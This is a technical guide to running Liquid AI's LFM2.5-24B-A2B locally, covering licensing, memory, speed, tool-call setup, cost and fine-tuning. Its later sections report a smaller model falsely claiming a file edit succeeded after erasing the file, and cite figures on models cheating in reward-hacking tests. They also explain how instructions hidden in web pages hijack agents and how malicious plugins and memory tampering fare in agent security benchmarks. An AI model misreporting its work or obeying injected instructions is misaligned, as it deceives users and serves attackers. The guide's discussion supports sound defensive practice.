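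The drawback is that Bonsai will probably write several times more slowly than LFM2.5-24B-A2B on a laptop, where reading from memory usually limits decode speed. Bonsai is dense, so the computer must read nearly all of its 5.9 gigabytes for every token, compared with 1 to 1.5 gigabytes for LFM2.5-24B-A2B at 4 bits. PrismML also warns that compressed models tend to accumulate errors in long tasks, and may drift from the goal or repeat an action that has already failed. It says the new version of Bonsai reduces this problem. The new version scored 90.5 on AppWorld, a test of tool use, up from 51.2 for the September version.

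Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which accepts images as well as text, on 4 December 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local use, coding and long texts. IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型* reports Alibaba's claim that it beats both Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini, a model of similar size from the American company Thinking Machines, on most tests. If it beats them at programming too, Qwen4-35B-A3B is far ahead of LFM2.5-24B-A2B at programming, with only slightly more active parameters.

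The Qwen model's memory needs are less clear. Its name gives 35 billion parameters, but its Hugging Face page lists 57 billion. The name may leave out some components (as with Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which stores about 8 billion parameters), or the page's automatic count may be wrong. At 4 bits the difference is 11 gigabytes, enough to determine whether the model fits on a 32-gigabyte laptop, so it is worth checking the file size before choosing a computer for it.

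MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, from the Chinese company ModelBest, is the closest match to LFM2.5-24B-A2B in active parameters. It was released on the same day as Qwen4-35B-A3B. Its 15 billion total parameters take up 7.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. IT之家 (2026) reports that it scored 123 out of 126 in the final of China's national mathematics olympiad, which is much harder than MATH-500. It also has the highest score on the AA-Index, a general ranking, of any model under 20 billion parameters, and it connects to OpenCode and several other harnesses.

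MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B can also run on a phone in about 3 gigabytes of memory, less than half the size of its 4-bit weights. ModelBest attributes its speed in this mode to "prefetch routing", which presumably means the model selects experts early enough for the phone to load them from storage before they are needed, instead of keeping them all in memory. The model generates 30 tokens per second this way, compared with 52 without a memory limit. No shared test shows whether MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B or LFM2.5-24B-A2B is the better agent.

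### Who may use it for free

Liquid AI publishes LFM2.5-24B-A2B under its LFM Open License v1.0. Anyone may download, modify and share the model, but a company with annual revenue of $10 million or more has to buy a separate licence to use it commercially. Liquid AI's *LFM3-1.7B-GGUF* download page lists the same licence for that smaller model, so the same limit applies.

The definitions make the limit stricter than it may seem. Liquid AI's *LFM License* defines commercial use as any use "for direct or indirect commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This would probably cover a large firm that used the model only to sort its own email. The revenue of parent companies and other companies under the same control also counts toward the limit. A start-up with $2 million in revenue is over the limit if a corporation with $500 million in revenue owns half of it.

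In an explanation dated 15 October 2026, Liquid AI says that companies of any size may test the models internally without paying. The licence contains no explicit exception for this, so a cautious company might ask for written confirmation before a long trial. According to the same explanation, if a small developer builds the model into a product and sells it to a hospital group with $200 million in revenue, the hospital group needs its own licence from Liquid AI.

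Non-profit organisations are exempt from the revenue limit for research and other non-commercial work, but for-profit schools are not. A company that grows past the limit must buy a licence to keep using the model commercially, including any version it has fine-tuned.

Apart from the revenue limit, the licence closely follows Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence:

| Question | LFM Open License v1.0 | Apache 2.0 |
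| --- | --- | --- |
| May a company with revenue of $10 million or more use it commercially? | Only with a separate licence | Yes |
| May a developer keep a fine-tuned version private? | Yes | Yes |
| Must anyone who shares the model pass on the licence and notices? | Yes | Yes |
| What happens after a breach? | All rights end and the user must delete every copy | It has no general termination clause |

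LFM2.5-24B-A2B is therefore open-weight rather than open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, does not accept licences that exclude particular users or commercial purposes. Liquid AI has also not published the training data.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen4-35B-A3B have no revenue limit, because Alibaba releases both under Apache 2.0. The terms can still depend on where a company gets its copy. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* page, for example, offers the model in a ready-to-run package with additional terms. Nemotron's OpenMDW licence also permits unrestricted commercial use, according to Kahawatungu.

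### Three users

LFM3-1.7B is the model to try first for a self-employed bookkeeper who has a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and wants an agent to sort email, keep a calendar and copy figures from invoices into a spreadsheet. It matches the 24B model on routine tasks like these and leaves most of the memory free. LFM2.5-24B-A2B uses about 15 gigabytes of memory at roughly 4 bits per parameter, according to PyTorchKR, so it would leave almost none for other programs. The licence is not an obstacle at a self-employed bookkeeper's level of revenue. If the invoices are scanned images, the bookkeeper will need the vision version or a program that extracts the text.

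LFM2.5-24B-A2B best suits a user like a small environmental consultancy with 32-gigabyte laptops that wants an agent to read confidential measurements, write short scripts to process them and fill in reports in a regulator's format. The work requires some science and programming, at which the model beats LFM3-1.7B, and strict attention to instructions. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is better at science and programming and would also fit at 4 bits, but it would run more slowly and leave less memory for everything else. The published scores don't settle which is better for this mixture of tasks. The consultancy should try both on a few dozen past reports, and choose Qwen if the scripts prove to be the hard part.

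LFM2.5-24B-A2B is the wrong choice for a programmer who wants an agent to fix bugs in private code at a company with $50 million in revenue, because it is much weaker at this work and the company would have to pay for a licence. Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B has the highest coding score of the models that fit on an ordinary laptop, and is the first choice for someone who can leave it running while doing something else. If it is too slow, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses far fewer parameters for each token and still fixes many more problems than Liquid AI's model. Qwen4-35B-A3B may be better than both Ternary Bonsai and Qwen3.6 if its file fits in the computer's memory.

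## Running it on a laptop or a server

A computer needs at least 24 gigabytes of memory to run LFM2.5-24B-A2B comfortably. The model generates more than 100 tokens per second on a high-end laptop and perhaps 50 on an ordinary one, which is fast enough for an agent to finish a research task in a few minutes.

### Does it fit in memory?

The parameters take up their number times the bits used for each, divided by eight. The model has about 23.97 billion, so at 16 bits they need 47.9 gigabytes. The cache that the attention layers keep for earlier tokens comes on top of this:

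cache in bytes = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values. With ten attention layers, eight key-value heads, 64 numbers per head and two bytes per number, the cache grows by 20,480 bytes per token. At 8,192 tokens that is 0.17 gigabytes, and at the full 131,072 tokens it is 2.7. This table gives the totals in gigabytes:

| Bits per parameter | Parameters alone | With 8,192 tokens | With 131,072 tokens |
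| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 47.9 | 48.1 | 50.6 |
| 8 | 24.0 | 24.1 | 26.7 |
| 4.8 | 14.4 | 14.5 | 17.1 |

If all 40 layers used ordinary multi-head attention, the cache for a full context window would take 43 gigabytes. The convolution layers in the actual model add less than half a megabyte.

The 4.8-bit row corresponds to Q4_K_M, a popular quantized version. According to PyTorchKR, Liquid AI measured 15 gigabytes of memory in use when running this version with an input of about 4,000 tokens. That is half a gigabyte more than the calculated figure, and the difference is probably working space for intermediate results. The February model is almost the same size, and its files also agree with the calculation. Its 16-bit files on Hugging Face total 47.7 gigabytes. Ollama's *lfm2:24b-q8_0* lists an 8-bit version at 25 gigabytes, and Ollama's *lfm2:24b* lists Q4_K_M at 14. Liquid AI's *LFM2-24B-A2B-ONNX*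 lists a 16-bit version at only 44 gigabytes, most likely because the figure is in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger.

A quantized file is slightly bigger than the bit count in its name implies because it stores scales as well as parameters. For example, with a scale of 0.04, a 4-bit version stores the parameters 0.12, −0.31, 0.07 and 0.21 as the whole numbers 3, −8, 2 and 5. Multiplying these by the scale gives 0.12, −0.32, 0.08 and 0.20. In Q8_0, each group of 32 parameters shares one 16-bit scale, which adds half a bit per parameter and is why Ollama's file is 25 gigabytes. Q4_K_M keeps some of the more sensitive matrices at higher precision, so it averages closer to five bits per parameter than four.

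Liquid AI calls the Q4_K_M version the best balance of size and quality in *Liquid Foundation Models*, the overview page of its documentation, but describes Q8_0 as a good balance in its list of common questions. These can both be true, because the list compares Q8_0 only with full precision and with Q4_0, a cruder 4-bit method. Liquid AI's benchmark table has no separate scores for quantized versions. A sensible approach is to start with Q4_K_M, then try a larger version on the same tasks if the agent makes careless errors and there is memory to spare.

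In practice, the choice depends on the machine:

- 16 gigabytes is too little, even for Q4_K_M.
- 24 gigabytes is enough for Q4_K_M. On a Mac, the graphics processor can by default use only about two thirds to three quarters of the memory, so a full context window may not fit.
- 32 gigabytes allows Q5_K_M or Q6_K, which take up roughly 17 and 20 gigabytes. Q8_0 with a full window would need 28, which is possible only with nearly everything else closed.
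- 64 gigabytes is enough for the 16-bit version, though it runs much more slowly than the others.

On a desktop with a small graphics card, the program llama.cpp can also leave the experts in main memory and keep on the card only the cache and the parameters that every token uses. There are about a billion of these parameters, and they take up only 0.6 gigabytes at 4.8 bits each.

### Why memory bandwidth limits the speed

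To write one token, the computer has to fetch every active parameter from memory. At 4.8 bits each, 2.45 billion active parameters come to 1.47 gigabytes. The processor does only about two operations per parameter, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. Memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes the chip can read per second, therefore sets an upper limit on decode speed.

Liquid AI reports 184 tokens per second on an Apple M5 Max, with llama.cpp, Q4_K_M and an input of about 4,000 tokens. At 1.47 gigabytes read per token, that is 270 gigabytes per second, or 44% of the 614 that the fastest version of the M5 Max can read. On an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a chip for laptops and small desktops, the model generates 114 tokens per second at Q4_K_M. That is 168 gigabytes per second, or 65% of the chip's maximum of 256. The speed is close to the 112 tokens per second that Liquid AI measured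 for the model's predecessor.

If bandwidth were the only limit, the M5 Max would write 418 tokens per second. The difference becomes clearer in milliseconds:

| | M5 Max | Ryzen AI Max+ 395 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured time per token | 5.4 | 8.8 |
| Time to read the parameters at full bandwidth | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Remainder | 3.0 | 3.0 |

On both chips, each token takes about 3 milliseconds longer than reading the parameters at full bandwidth would. The exact match is partly luck, since real programs never reach full bandwidth. But some fixed delay is likely, because the computer has to start hundreds of small operations in sequence across 40 layers, and it cannot fetch a layer's experts until the router has chosen them. With so few active parameters, this delay is a large share of the time per token.

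By the same arithmetic, the time per token on another machine is roughly 1.47 gigabytes divided by its memory bandwidth, plus 3 milliseconds. An ordinary laptop with two channels of DDR5 memory reads about 90 gigabytes per second, so it should generate about 50 tokens per second. A basic M5, at 153 gigabytes per second, should generate about 80. These estimates are probably too high for a computer with a slow processor.

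Using more bits per parameter slows the model down because it has to read more data for each token. With Q8_0, the M5 Max would write about 137 tokens per second and the Ryzen about 76. A long text also slows the model down, because each attention layer reads its whole cache for every new token. At 50,000 tokens, the model reads an extra gigabyte for each token it writes, and the M5 Max's speed would fall from 184 to about 140 tokens per second. With a full context window, it would be about 100. Published speeds measured after 4,000 tokens therefore overstate how fast any model would run on long agent tasks.

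Liquid AI claims its model is up to 1.7 times as fast as comparable models. The difference in active parameters explains almost all of that speedup if the comparison is with Gemma, but only a small part if it is with Qwen.

### How long an agent step takes

If the model reasons for 1,000 tokens before each tool call and uses another 100 for the call itself, it must generate 24,000 tokens for a 20-step housing briefing with 2,000 tokens of final text.

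| Computer | Tokens per second | One step | Whole briefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M5 Max | 184 (measured) | 6 seconds | 2.2 minutes |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 114 (measured) | 10 seconds | 3.5 minutes |
| Basic M5 | about 80 (estimated) | 14 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Ordinary DDR5 laptop | about 50 (estimated) | 22 seconds | 8 minutes |

The growing text would add somewhat to these times, and so would reading the input. When reading, unlike when writing, the computer can process many tokens at once and use each parameter it fetches for all of them, so reading speed depends mainly on how fast it does arithmetic. If a laptop reads 1,000 tokens per second, a web page of 4,000 tokens adds four seconds to a step.

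That assumes the computer reads only the new text at each step. A program such as llama.cpp keeps the cache from the previous step and reuses it as long as the start of the text is unchanged. Some harnesses insert the current time near the top of their instructions, or rewrite old messages to save space. The computer may then have to read the whole text again, which at 50,000 tokens would take 50 seconds per step. The convolution layers make it harder to reuse part of the cache, because they keep only their last few values. A program can return to an earlier point in the text only if it saved a copy of those values at that point. If an agent pauses for a long time before every step, the first thing to check is whether the harness is changing earlier text.

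### Speeding it up with a draft model

Liquid AI also offers a draft model for speculative decoding with LFM2.5-24B-A2B. The small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, so the method affects speed but not output quality. Liquid AI reports speed-ups of up to 2.87 times on personal devices and up to 3.18 times on a graphics processor for three smaller LFM2.5 models.

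The 24B model will probably gain less than the best of those. In a dense model, checking five tokens requires reading hardly more data than writing one. In a mixture of experts, each of the five tokens may need different experts. If the router chose at random, the computer would read about 7.4 billion parameters for the five tokens, compared with 2.45 billion for one. On the M5 Max, a pass would then take nearly twice as long, so the draft model would speed up generation only if each pass of the large model yielded more than about two tokens. Neighbouring tokens probably share some experts, which would make a speedup more likely. The most promising uses are code and fixed formats, where the next tokens are easy to guess.

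### Choosing the software

Liquid AI publishes the model in several file formats, and each suits different programs:

| Program | Format | Best suited to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| llama.cpp | GGUF | Almost any laptop or desktop, with or without a graphics card |
| Ollama, LM Studio | GGUF | People who want simpler installation or a desktop application |
| MLX | MLX | Macs with Apple's own chips |
| ONNX Runtime | ONNX | Developers who build the model into an application |
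| vLLM | Original 16-bit files | Servers that handle many requests |
| SGLang | Original 16-bit files | Servers that need short delays under heavy load |

For one person with one computer, llama.cpp is the safest choice. It runs on every common system, and Liquid AI used it to measure the speeds above, so users can compare their own results with those. MLX may be faster on a Mac, but the 8-bit version that Liquid AI recommends for it is too large for a 32-gigabyte Mac at default settings, so owners of those Macs would need a version with fewer bits.

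Liquid AI documents a short installation for the February model on a Mac or Linux computer. With the new model's name, a chosen quantization and a limit on the context, it becomes:

```
brew install llama.cpp
llama serve -hf LiquidAI/LFM2.5-24B-A2B-GGUF:Q4_K_M -c 65536
```

The second line downloads the file on first use and starts a local server with a browser chat page and an interface for other programs. The number at the end is the context window in tokens. Setting it to half the model's maximum requires 1.3 gigabytes of cache and is a reasonable start on a 24-gigabyte machine.

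### The chat template and tool calls

The model comes with a chat template, a small script that combines the messages in a conversation into one text and marks each as coming from the harness's instructions, the user, the model or a tool. According to PyTorchKR, the template for LFM2.5-24B-A2B always opens the model's turn with a marker that begins a chain of thought, so users have no switch to turn reasoning off.

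The server then separates the output into reasoning, tool calls and answer. LFM models write a tool call as a line of Python, such as `[web_search(query="housing law start date")]`, between two special markers. Most harnesses expect calls in the structured format that OpenAI made common, so a parser has to translate them. On SGLang, the setting is `--tool-call-parser lfm2`, which Liquid AI documents for the whole LFM2.5 series. vLLM's *LFM2.5 Usage Guide* uses the same parser name and adds a second setting, `--enable-auto-tool-choice`. Without the parser, the harness receives the call as ordinary text and doesn't run the search.

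SGLang uses different reasoning parsers for LFM2.5-8B-A1B and LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking. The 8B model writes the opening marker for its reasoning itself, while the 24B model's template supplies it. A command copied from the 8B model could therefore put the 24B model's reasoning in the wrong place, so the command on the 24B model's own page is the right one to use.

An error in the template itself can be harder to notice. A Hugging Face user reported in *Fix chat template* that the February model's template left out the model's earlier tool calls when it rebuilt the conversation. The rebuilt conversation showed that the model had taken a turn, but not what it had done. The model still completed four-step tasks, but it missed the last two steps in all three runs of a six-step task. With a corrected template, it completed all three runs. Three runs are few, but the cause is clear. Anyone who sets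 up the October model can test for the same fault with a task that needs six calls in a fixed order. A test with only one or two calls would not reveal it.

### Sampling settings

At each step, the model gives every token a score, and the server turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The server first divides the scores by a setting called temperature, so a lower temperature makes it favour the likelier tokens more strongly. If "March" is twice as likely as "May" at a temperature of 1, it is 32 times as likely at 0.2 and 1,024 times as likely at 0.1. Two other common settings are top-k, which restricts the choice to the k most likely tokens, and a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

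Liquid AI recommends different values for different models, and users should take those for the 24B model from its model card. The values for three of its relatives show how much they vary, though all three use a repetition penalty of 1.05:

| Model | Top-k | Temperature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 80 | 0.2 |
| LFM2-24B-A2B (no reasoning) | 50 | 0.1 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | 50 | 0.05 |

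The server may not apply the right sampling settings. Ollama's package of the February model, for example, sets the temperature to 0.3, three times what Liquid AI recommends. For the LFM2.5 models, Liquid AI advises sending the settings with every request, because some of the models come without defaults.

The chain of thought counts towards the limit on output length. An example in the model card allows 4,096 tokens, according to PyTorchKR. If the reasoning exceeds the limit, the server cuts the model off before it writes a tool call or an answer, and the agent appears to do nothing. For SGLang, Liquid AI advises leaving the limit unset unless there is a reason to cap the output.

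### Connecting a harness

To use a local model, a harness such as OpenClaw needs the server's address, the model's name and the format the server uses. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B-DSpark-GGUF* gives two commands for setting this up with a smaller model. The first registers the llama.cpp server as a custom provider in OpenAI's format and makes the model the default, and the second sends it a test message. The same steps should work for the 24B model if the name is changed. Liquid AI also has a guide to local agents that covers Hermes Agent and Pi.

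The harness's context setting should match the server's. If the server allows 65,536 tokens but the harness is set to 131,072, the harness will not shorten the conversation in time and requests will start to fail partway through a task. A first trial should use a folder of copied files, since the OpenClaw command includes an option to accept the risks of giving an agent access to the computer.

### When a server makes sense

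A server handling many requests together can fetch each parameter once and use it for every request that needs it. Liquid AI reports a total of up to 21,000 tokens per second across many requests on a single NVIDIA B300, a data-centre processor. If 256 requests were running at once, each would receive about 82 tokens per second, less than half the speed a single user gets on an M5 Max.

The speed advantage over other models also depends on the load. PyTorchKR reports that on the B300, at 32 or more simultaneous requests, LFM2.5-24B-A2B was faster than the models Liquid AI compared it with. At 16 or fewer, it was slower than Qwen3.6, even though it has fewer active parameters. This is probably because active parameters describe the work for one token, whereas a busy server has to read every expert that any of its current tokens needs.

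LFM2.5-24B-A2B uses four of 64 experts per layer, so a token leaves any given expert unused 15 times out of 16. With B requests and random routing, the server reads a share of 1 − (15/16)ᴮ of the experts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 smaller experts per layer and uses eight of them, plus one that serves every token, so its share grows more slowly. Estimates based on the two designs give the following amounts, in billions of parameters read for each round of tokens:

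| Simultaneous requests | LFM2.5-24B-A2B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 16 | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| 32 | 21.1 | 22.5 |
| 64 | 23.6 | 30.0 |

The estimate puts the point where the two models' ranking reverses at about 24 requests, between the 16 and 32 in the measurements. Beyond that point, LFM2.5-24B-A2B has few new experts left to read, while Qwen still has many. The estimate assumes random routing, but real routing is not random, so the close agreement may be partly coincidental.

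The estimate does not explain why Qwen would also be faster with a single request. On a B300, reading 2.5 billion parameters takes well under a millisecond, so the fixed overhead of each layer matters most, and better-tuned code could determine which model is faster. Speculative decoding might also have contributed, if Liquid AI's test used it for Qwen. It helps most on a lightly loaded server. As LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) explains, a server that handles B requests with K proposed tokens each has to check B × K tokens at every step, which at high loads takes more time than it saves.

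An office of ten people will seldom have 32 agents writing at once, so speed is no reason for it to choose LFM2.5-24B-A2B over Qwen on a data-centre processor. A company that processes thousands of documents overnight can keep that many requests running at once, and would benefit from the extra speed.

The server also needs a separate cache for each request. At 50,000 tokens each, 32 requests need 33 gigabytes of cache. The cache and the 16-bit parameters together take 81 gigabytes, slightly more than a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold. Storing the parameters at 8 bits would make both fit.

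### What the cloud version costs

Anyone who can send their data off-site can use Liquid AI's own cloud service instead. *LFM2.5-24B-A2B API Pricing & Speed* listed prices of $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens, with a lower rate of $0.025 per million for input tokens still cached from an earlier request.

The housing briefing shows how much the lower rate saves. Suppose the text starts at 12,000 tokens and grows by 4,000 at each of 20 steps. The model then reads a million tokens in total, but only 88,000 are new.

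| Item | Tokens | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New input | 88,000 | $0.004 |
| Cached input | 912,000 | $0.023 |
| Output, including reasoning | 24,000 | $0.017 |
| Total | | $0.044 |

Without the cache discount, the briefing would cost 6.7 cents. Reasoning accounts for 1.4 cents, about a third of the discounted price. On a laptop that draws 100 watts, four minutes of work uses less than 0.01 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a fraction of a cent.

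The cloud version stores parameters at 8 bits, so its answers may differ slightly from a 4-bit laptop copy's. It also limits each response to 8,192 tokens, which is plenty for a typical step but not for a very long chain of thought. Running the same few tasks on both versions is a quick way to check whether quantization or a faulty template is harming the local copy.

### Fine-tuning

Liquid AI's documentation lists the 24B model as trainable with TRL, a Hugging Face library for training language models. Its general advice covers full fine-tuning and two methods that need less memory, LoRA and QLoRA. Liquid AI also names Halo, a tool for training mixture-of-experts models across several graphics processors.

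Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. With the usual settings, the computer stores about 16 bytes for each one: the parameter at two levels of precision, its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and two running averages that steady the changes. For 24 billion parameters, that is 384 gigabytes before counting the training text. Holding this much would take at least five 80-gigabyte processors, and in practice more. The small number of active parameters reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed.

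LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to some of the matrices. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has 4.2 million numbers, but its correction is the product of two thin matrices, 2,048 by 16 and 16 by 2,048, which have 65,536 numbers in total. Corrections of this size for all the convolution and attention layers would add about 8 million parameters. The frozen model still takes 48 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and training needs more space for its intermediate results, so one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory is a realistic minimum.

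QLoRA reduces memory use further by storing the frozen model at about 4 bits per parameter. In theory, the parameters would then take up 12 to 14 gigabytes, which would allow training on short texts with a 24-gigabyte card. But some training libraries quantize only ordinary matrices and skip the experts because they are stored in a different form. The experts hold 96% of the parameters, so the model would still need almost 48 gigabytes. Users can check for this by loading the model and measuring its memory use before paying for a smaller machine.

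The February model's card links to seven notebooks for continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and two kinds of training from preferences or rewards. The October model has none, so a developer has to adapt one of these. Besides changing the model's name, the developer should make the training examples follow the new chat template and include a chain of thought before each answer, because examples without one could teach the model to stop reasoning. If the main goal is for the agent to know a company's documents or follow its house style, retrieval and clearer instructions are worth trying first because they take much less work.

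## What goes wrong with a local agent and how to check its work

A user who reads only an agent's final message will miss some of its worst mistakes. The message may describe an edit the agent never made, or give a date the agent misread 15 steps earlier.

Users of LFM2.5-2.6B have reported several such failures. LFM2.5-24B-A2B may fail in similar ways, since it uses about as many parameters per token and was trained in nearly the same way. Its larger size may make these errors rarer, but the reports can't show by how much.

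### False reports of success

A user commenting on the Hugging Face article about LFM2.5-2.6B described a run in which the model fetched data through a tool in the wrong format and presented the incorrect data as fact without warning. Gemma 4 E4B did not make this mistake in a similar run. The user suspected that a stricter prompt might have prevented LFM2.5-2.6B's error.

Another user asked for an edit to a file. The first attempt failed, so the model rewrote the file and erased the rest of its contents. It then kept reporting that the edit was correct, even after it had reread the file and the user had pointed out the loss. Later it could not find the file in a directory of only three files. The user felt that the model starts well but "falls apart later" as the context grows.

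These are single accounts, so they don't show how often such errors happen. But the second one shows why asking an agent to check its own work is a weak test. The false claim is still in the conversation, and the model may continue from it. Opening the file or comparing it with an earlier copy is safer. A version-control program such as Git lists every changed line, so 300 deleted lines are easy to notice when the user asked to change only one. After a failure like this, the user should restore the file and start a new session without the false claim.

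A small program between the tool and the model can catch malformed data by checking that a table has the expected columns or that a date field contains a date, and return an error if the check fails. The user can also tell the agent to quote the passage behind each important claim. A program can then confirm that the passage exists, though a person still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

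A third failure, which is easier to notice, is a stray tool call where the final answer should be. Users report this on Liquid AI's page for LFM2.5-2.6B. One says it tends to happen after five or more rounds of tool use, even when no tools are available. The cause is unclear, and that user asked whether 6-bit quantization contributed. Shorter sessions and a higher-precision file are reasonable to try.

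If tools fail from the first call, the cause is more likely to be the set-up than the model. One user in *This Model Has Virtually No Broad Knowledge*, a discussion of LFM2.5-8B-A1B, could not get any tools to work until they replaced the chat template that came with a third-party copy of the model.

### How one wrong step spreads

Suppose at step four the agent mistakes the date parliament passed the housing law for the date it takes effect. It then looks up what landlords must do before that date and builds the briefing around it. Every later step may be sound, and the finished briefing will be consistent, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

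An agent that gets each step right with probability p has a pⁿ chance of getting all n steps right, assuming its errors are independent and it corrects none of them. At 95% per step, its chance of getting all 20 steps of a task right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
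| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% |

Real agents correct some errors, especially when a tool returns an error message. If an agent repaired four out of five errors, a 5% error rate per step would in effect be 1%, and the agent would complete 82% of 20-step tasks. Some errors are also harmless, such as a search that finds nothing useful.

Errors are not independent either. An agent might always use one tool correctly and another only 90% of the time. If half of its 20-step tasks used only the first tool and half used only the second, its average reliability would still be 95% per step, but it would complete 56% of the tasks instead of the 36% expected if every step had the same 95% chance of success.

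An agent may also become less reliable as the conversation grows, as the comments on LFM2.5-2.6B suggest. If it had a 99% chance of getting each of the first ten steps right and a 91% chance for each of the next ten, it would complete 35% of 20-step tasks. Someone who had tested it only on five-step tasks would have measured 99% accuracy per step and expected it to complete 82% of 20-step tasks. Test tasks should therefore be as long as the real ones.

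Dividing a task into stages and checking each one can make an agent much more reliable. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a five-step stage succeeds 77% of the time. If a check catches every failure and the agent gets one more attempt, the stage succeeds 95% of the time, and four such stages all succeed 81% of the time. This assumes that the second attempt does not repeat the first one's mistake. For the housing briefing, the first stage could end with a list of dates and links, which the user checks before the agent writes anything.

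### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

A web page or email can contain instructions for an agent to do something its user never asked for. The American standards agency NIST calls this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. For example, a page about the housing law might include an instruction for AI assistants to recommend a particular law firm. The harness puts the page and the user's request into the same text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish which parts it should follow.

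The usual sign that an agent has been hijacked is an action or recommendation unrelated to the request, but there may be no visible sign. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and no model resisted them all.

The company that ran the competition released newer figures on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan (2026) announced a public tracker with 17 safety tests, including one for prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* list these results, which show how often attackers succeeded within 15 attacks:

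| Model | Weights | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Open | 94.3% |

The risk from a single attack is lower. If all 15 attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 17% chance of success against the Nemotron model, 7% against Kimi and 0.2% against Gemini 4 Argon. These are rough estimates because real attacks vary in difficulty.

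Neither article gives a figure for a Liquid AI model, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is not the Nemotron that Liquid AI compared its model with. Models with closed weights can behave badly too. In the tracker's test of reward hacking, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, while GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8%. Gray Swan does paid work for AI companies, though it says it funds the public tests itself. It developed 12 of those tests with NVIDIA, whose model did worst on prompt injection. Until someone publishes a result for LFM2.5-24B-A2B, it is prudent to assume that a hidden instruction can take control of it.

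### Which defences helped OpenClaw

Prompt injection is only one way to attack an agent. *SafeClawBench* used 436 tasks to test whether OpenClaw and two similar harnesses protect their users. Each task ran in a container with a copy of the real harness and fake passwords. A program then checked nine places where the passwords should not appear. Attacks succeeded up to 69% of the time.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for a version with 406 tasks, renamed SafeClawArena. 100 tasks involve malicious add-ons, 60 involve tampering with the agent's memory or settings, 146 test whether passwords leak, and 100 test prompt injection. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. NemoClaw runs the tools in a separate process from the main program, while SeClaw removes some features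 and adds a range of defences.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2 | 68.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4 | 55.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2 | 45.1 | 49.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9 | 20.2 | 20.9 |
| Average | 53.5 | 51.7 | 34.9 |

All five are closed models that predate LFM2.5-24B-A2B, and newer versions of the harnesses may be safer. The results can still help users decide which precautions to take.

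Separating the processes lowered the average by only 1.8 points. A container gives little protection if the agent's passwords are inside it. SeClaw lowered the average much more, largely because it doesn't load plugins that come with "skills", the add-on packages that teach an agent new tasks. A plugin is code that runs inside the harness, so the model cannot block it. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw and never on SeClaw. Researchers have found more than 1,184 malicious skills on OpenClaw's official marketplace.

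SeClaw's other defences varied in effectiveness. Limiting what skills may do cut the success rate of the attacks it targeted by 28 points, and requiring actions to be authorised cut the success rate of prompt injection by 9. Screening incoming text with a second model cut the success rate of the attacks it targeted by 6 points, and checking the agent's memory cut it by about 1. The same defences can help one model and not another. Prompt injection succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 58% of cases on OpenClaw and 71% on SeClaw.

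LFM2.5-24B-A2B's main strength is following instructions, which can be a weakness here. On NemoClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a harmful script in eight of 20 tasks in which GPT-5.4 declined to. The script came with a skill that looked legitimate, and the user had asked for it. But Opus was by far the safer model overall on OpenClaw, so a model that follows instructions well isn't necessarily easy to hijack.

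### Is a local agent private?

Liquid AI describes LFM2.5-24B-A2B as built for "fast, private agents". The model runs on the device, but the agent is private only if its tools keep data there too. Liquid AI's *No Cloud, No Waiting* describes a desktop agent that meets this condition, with the February model and its tools running entirely on a laptop.

Many useful agents need the internet. In *Liquid AI 發表 LFM2.5 開源模型 助企業建構在地 AI 工作流程*, a news article on the October model, 何 (2026) warns that an agent connected to outside tools can still send data off the device. This data can include search queries, email attachments and any file the agent saves in a folder that syncs with a cloud service.

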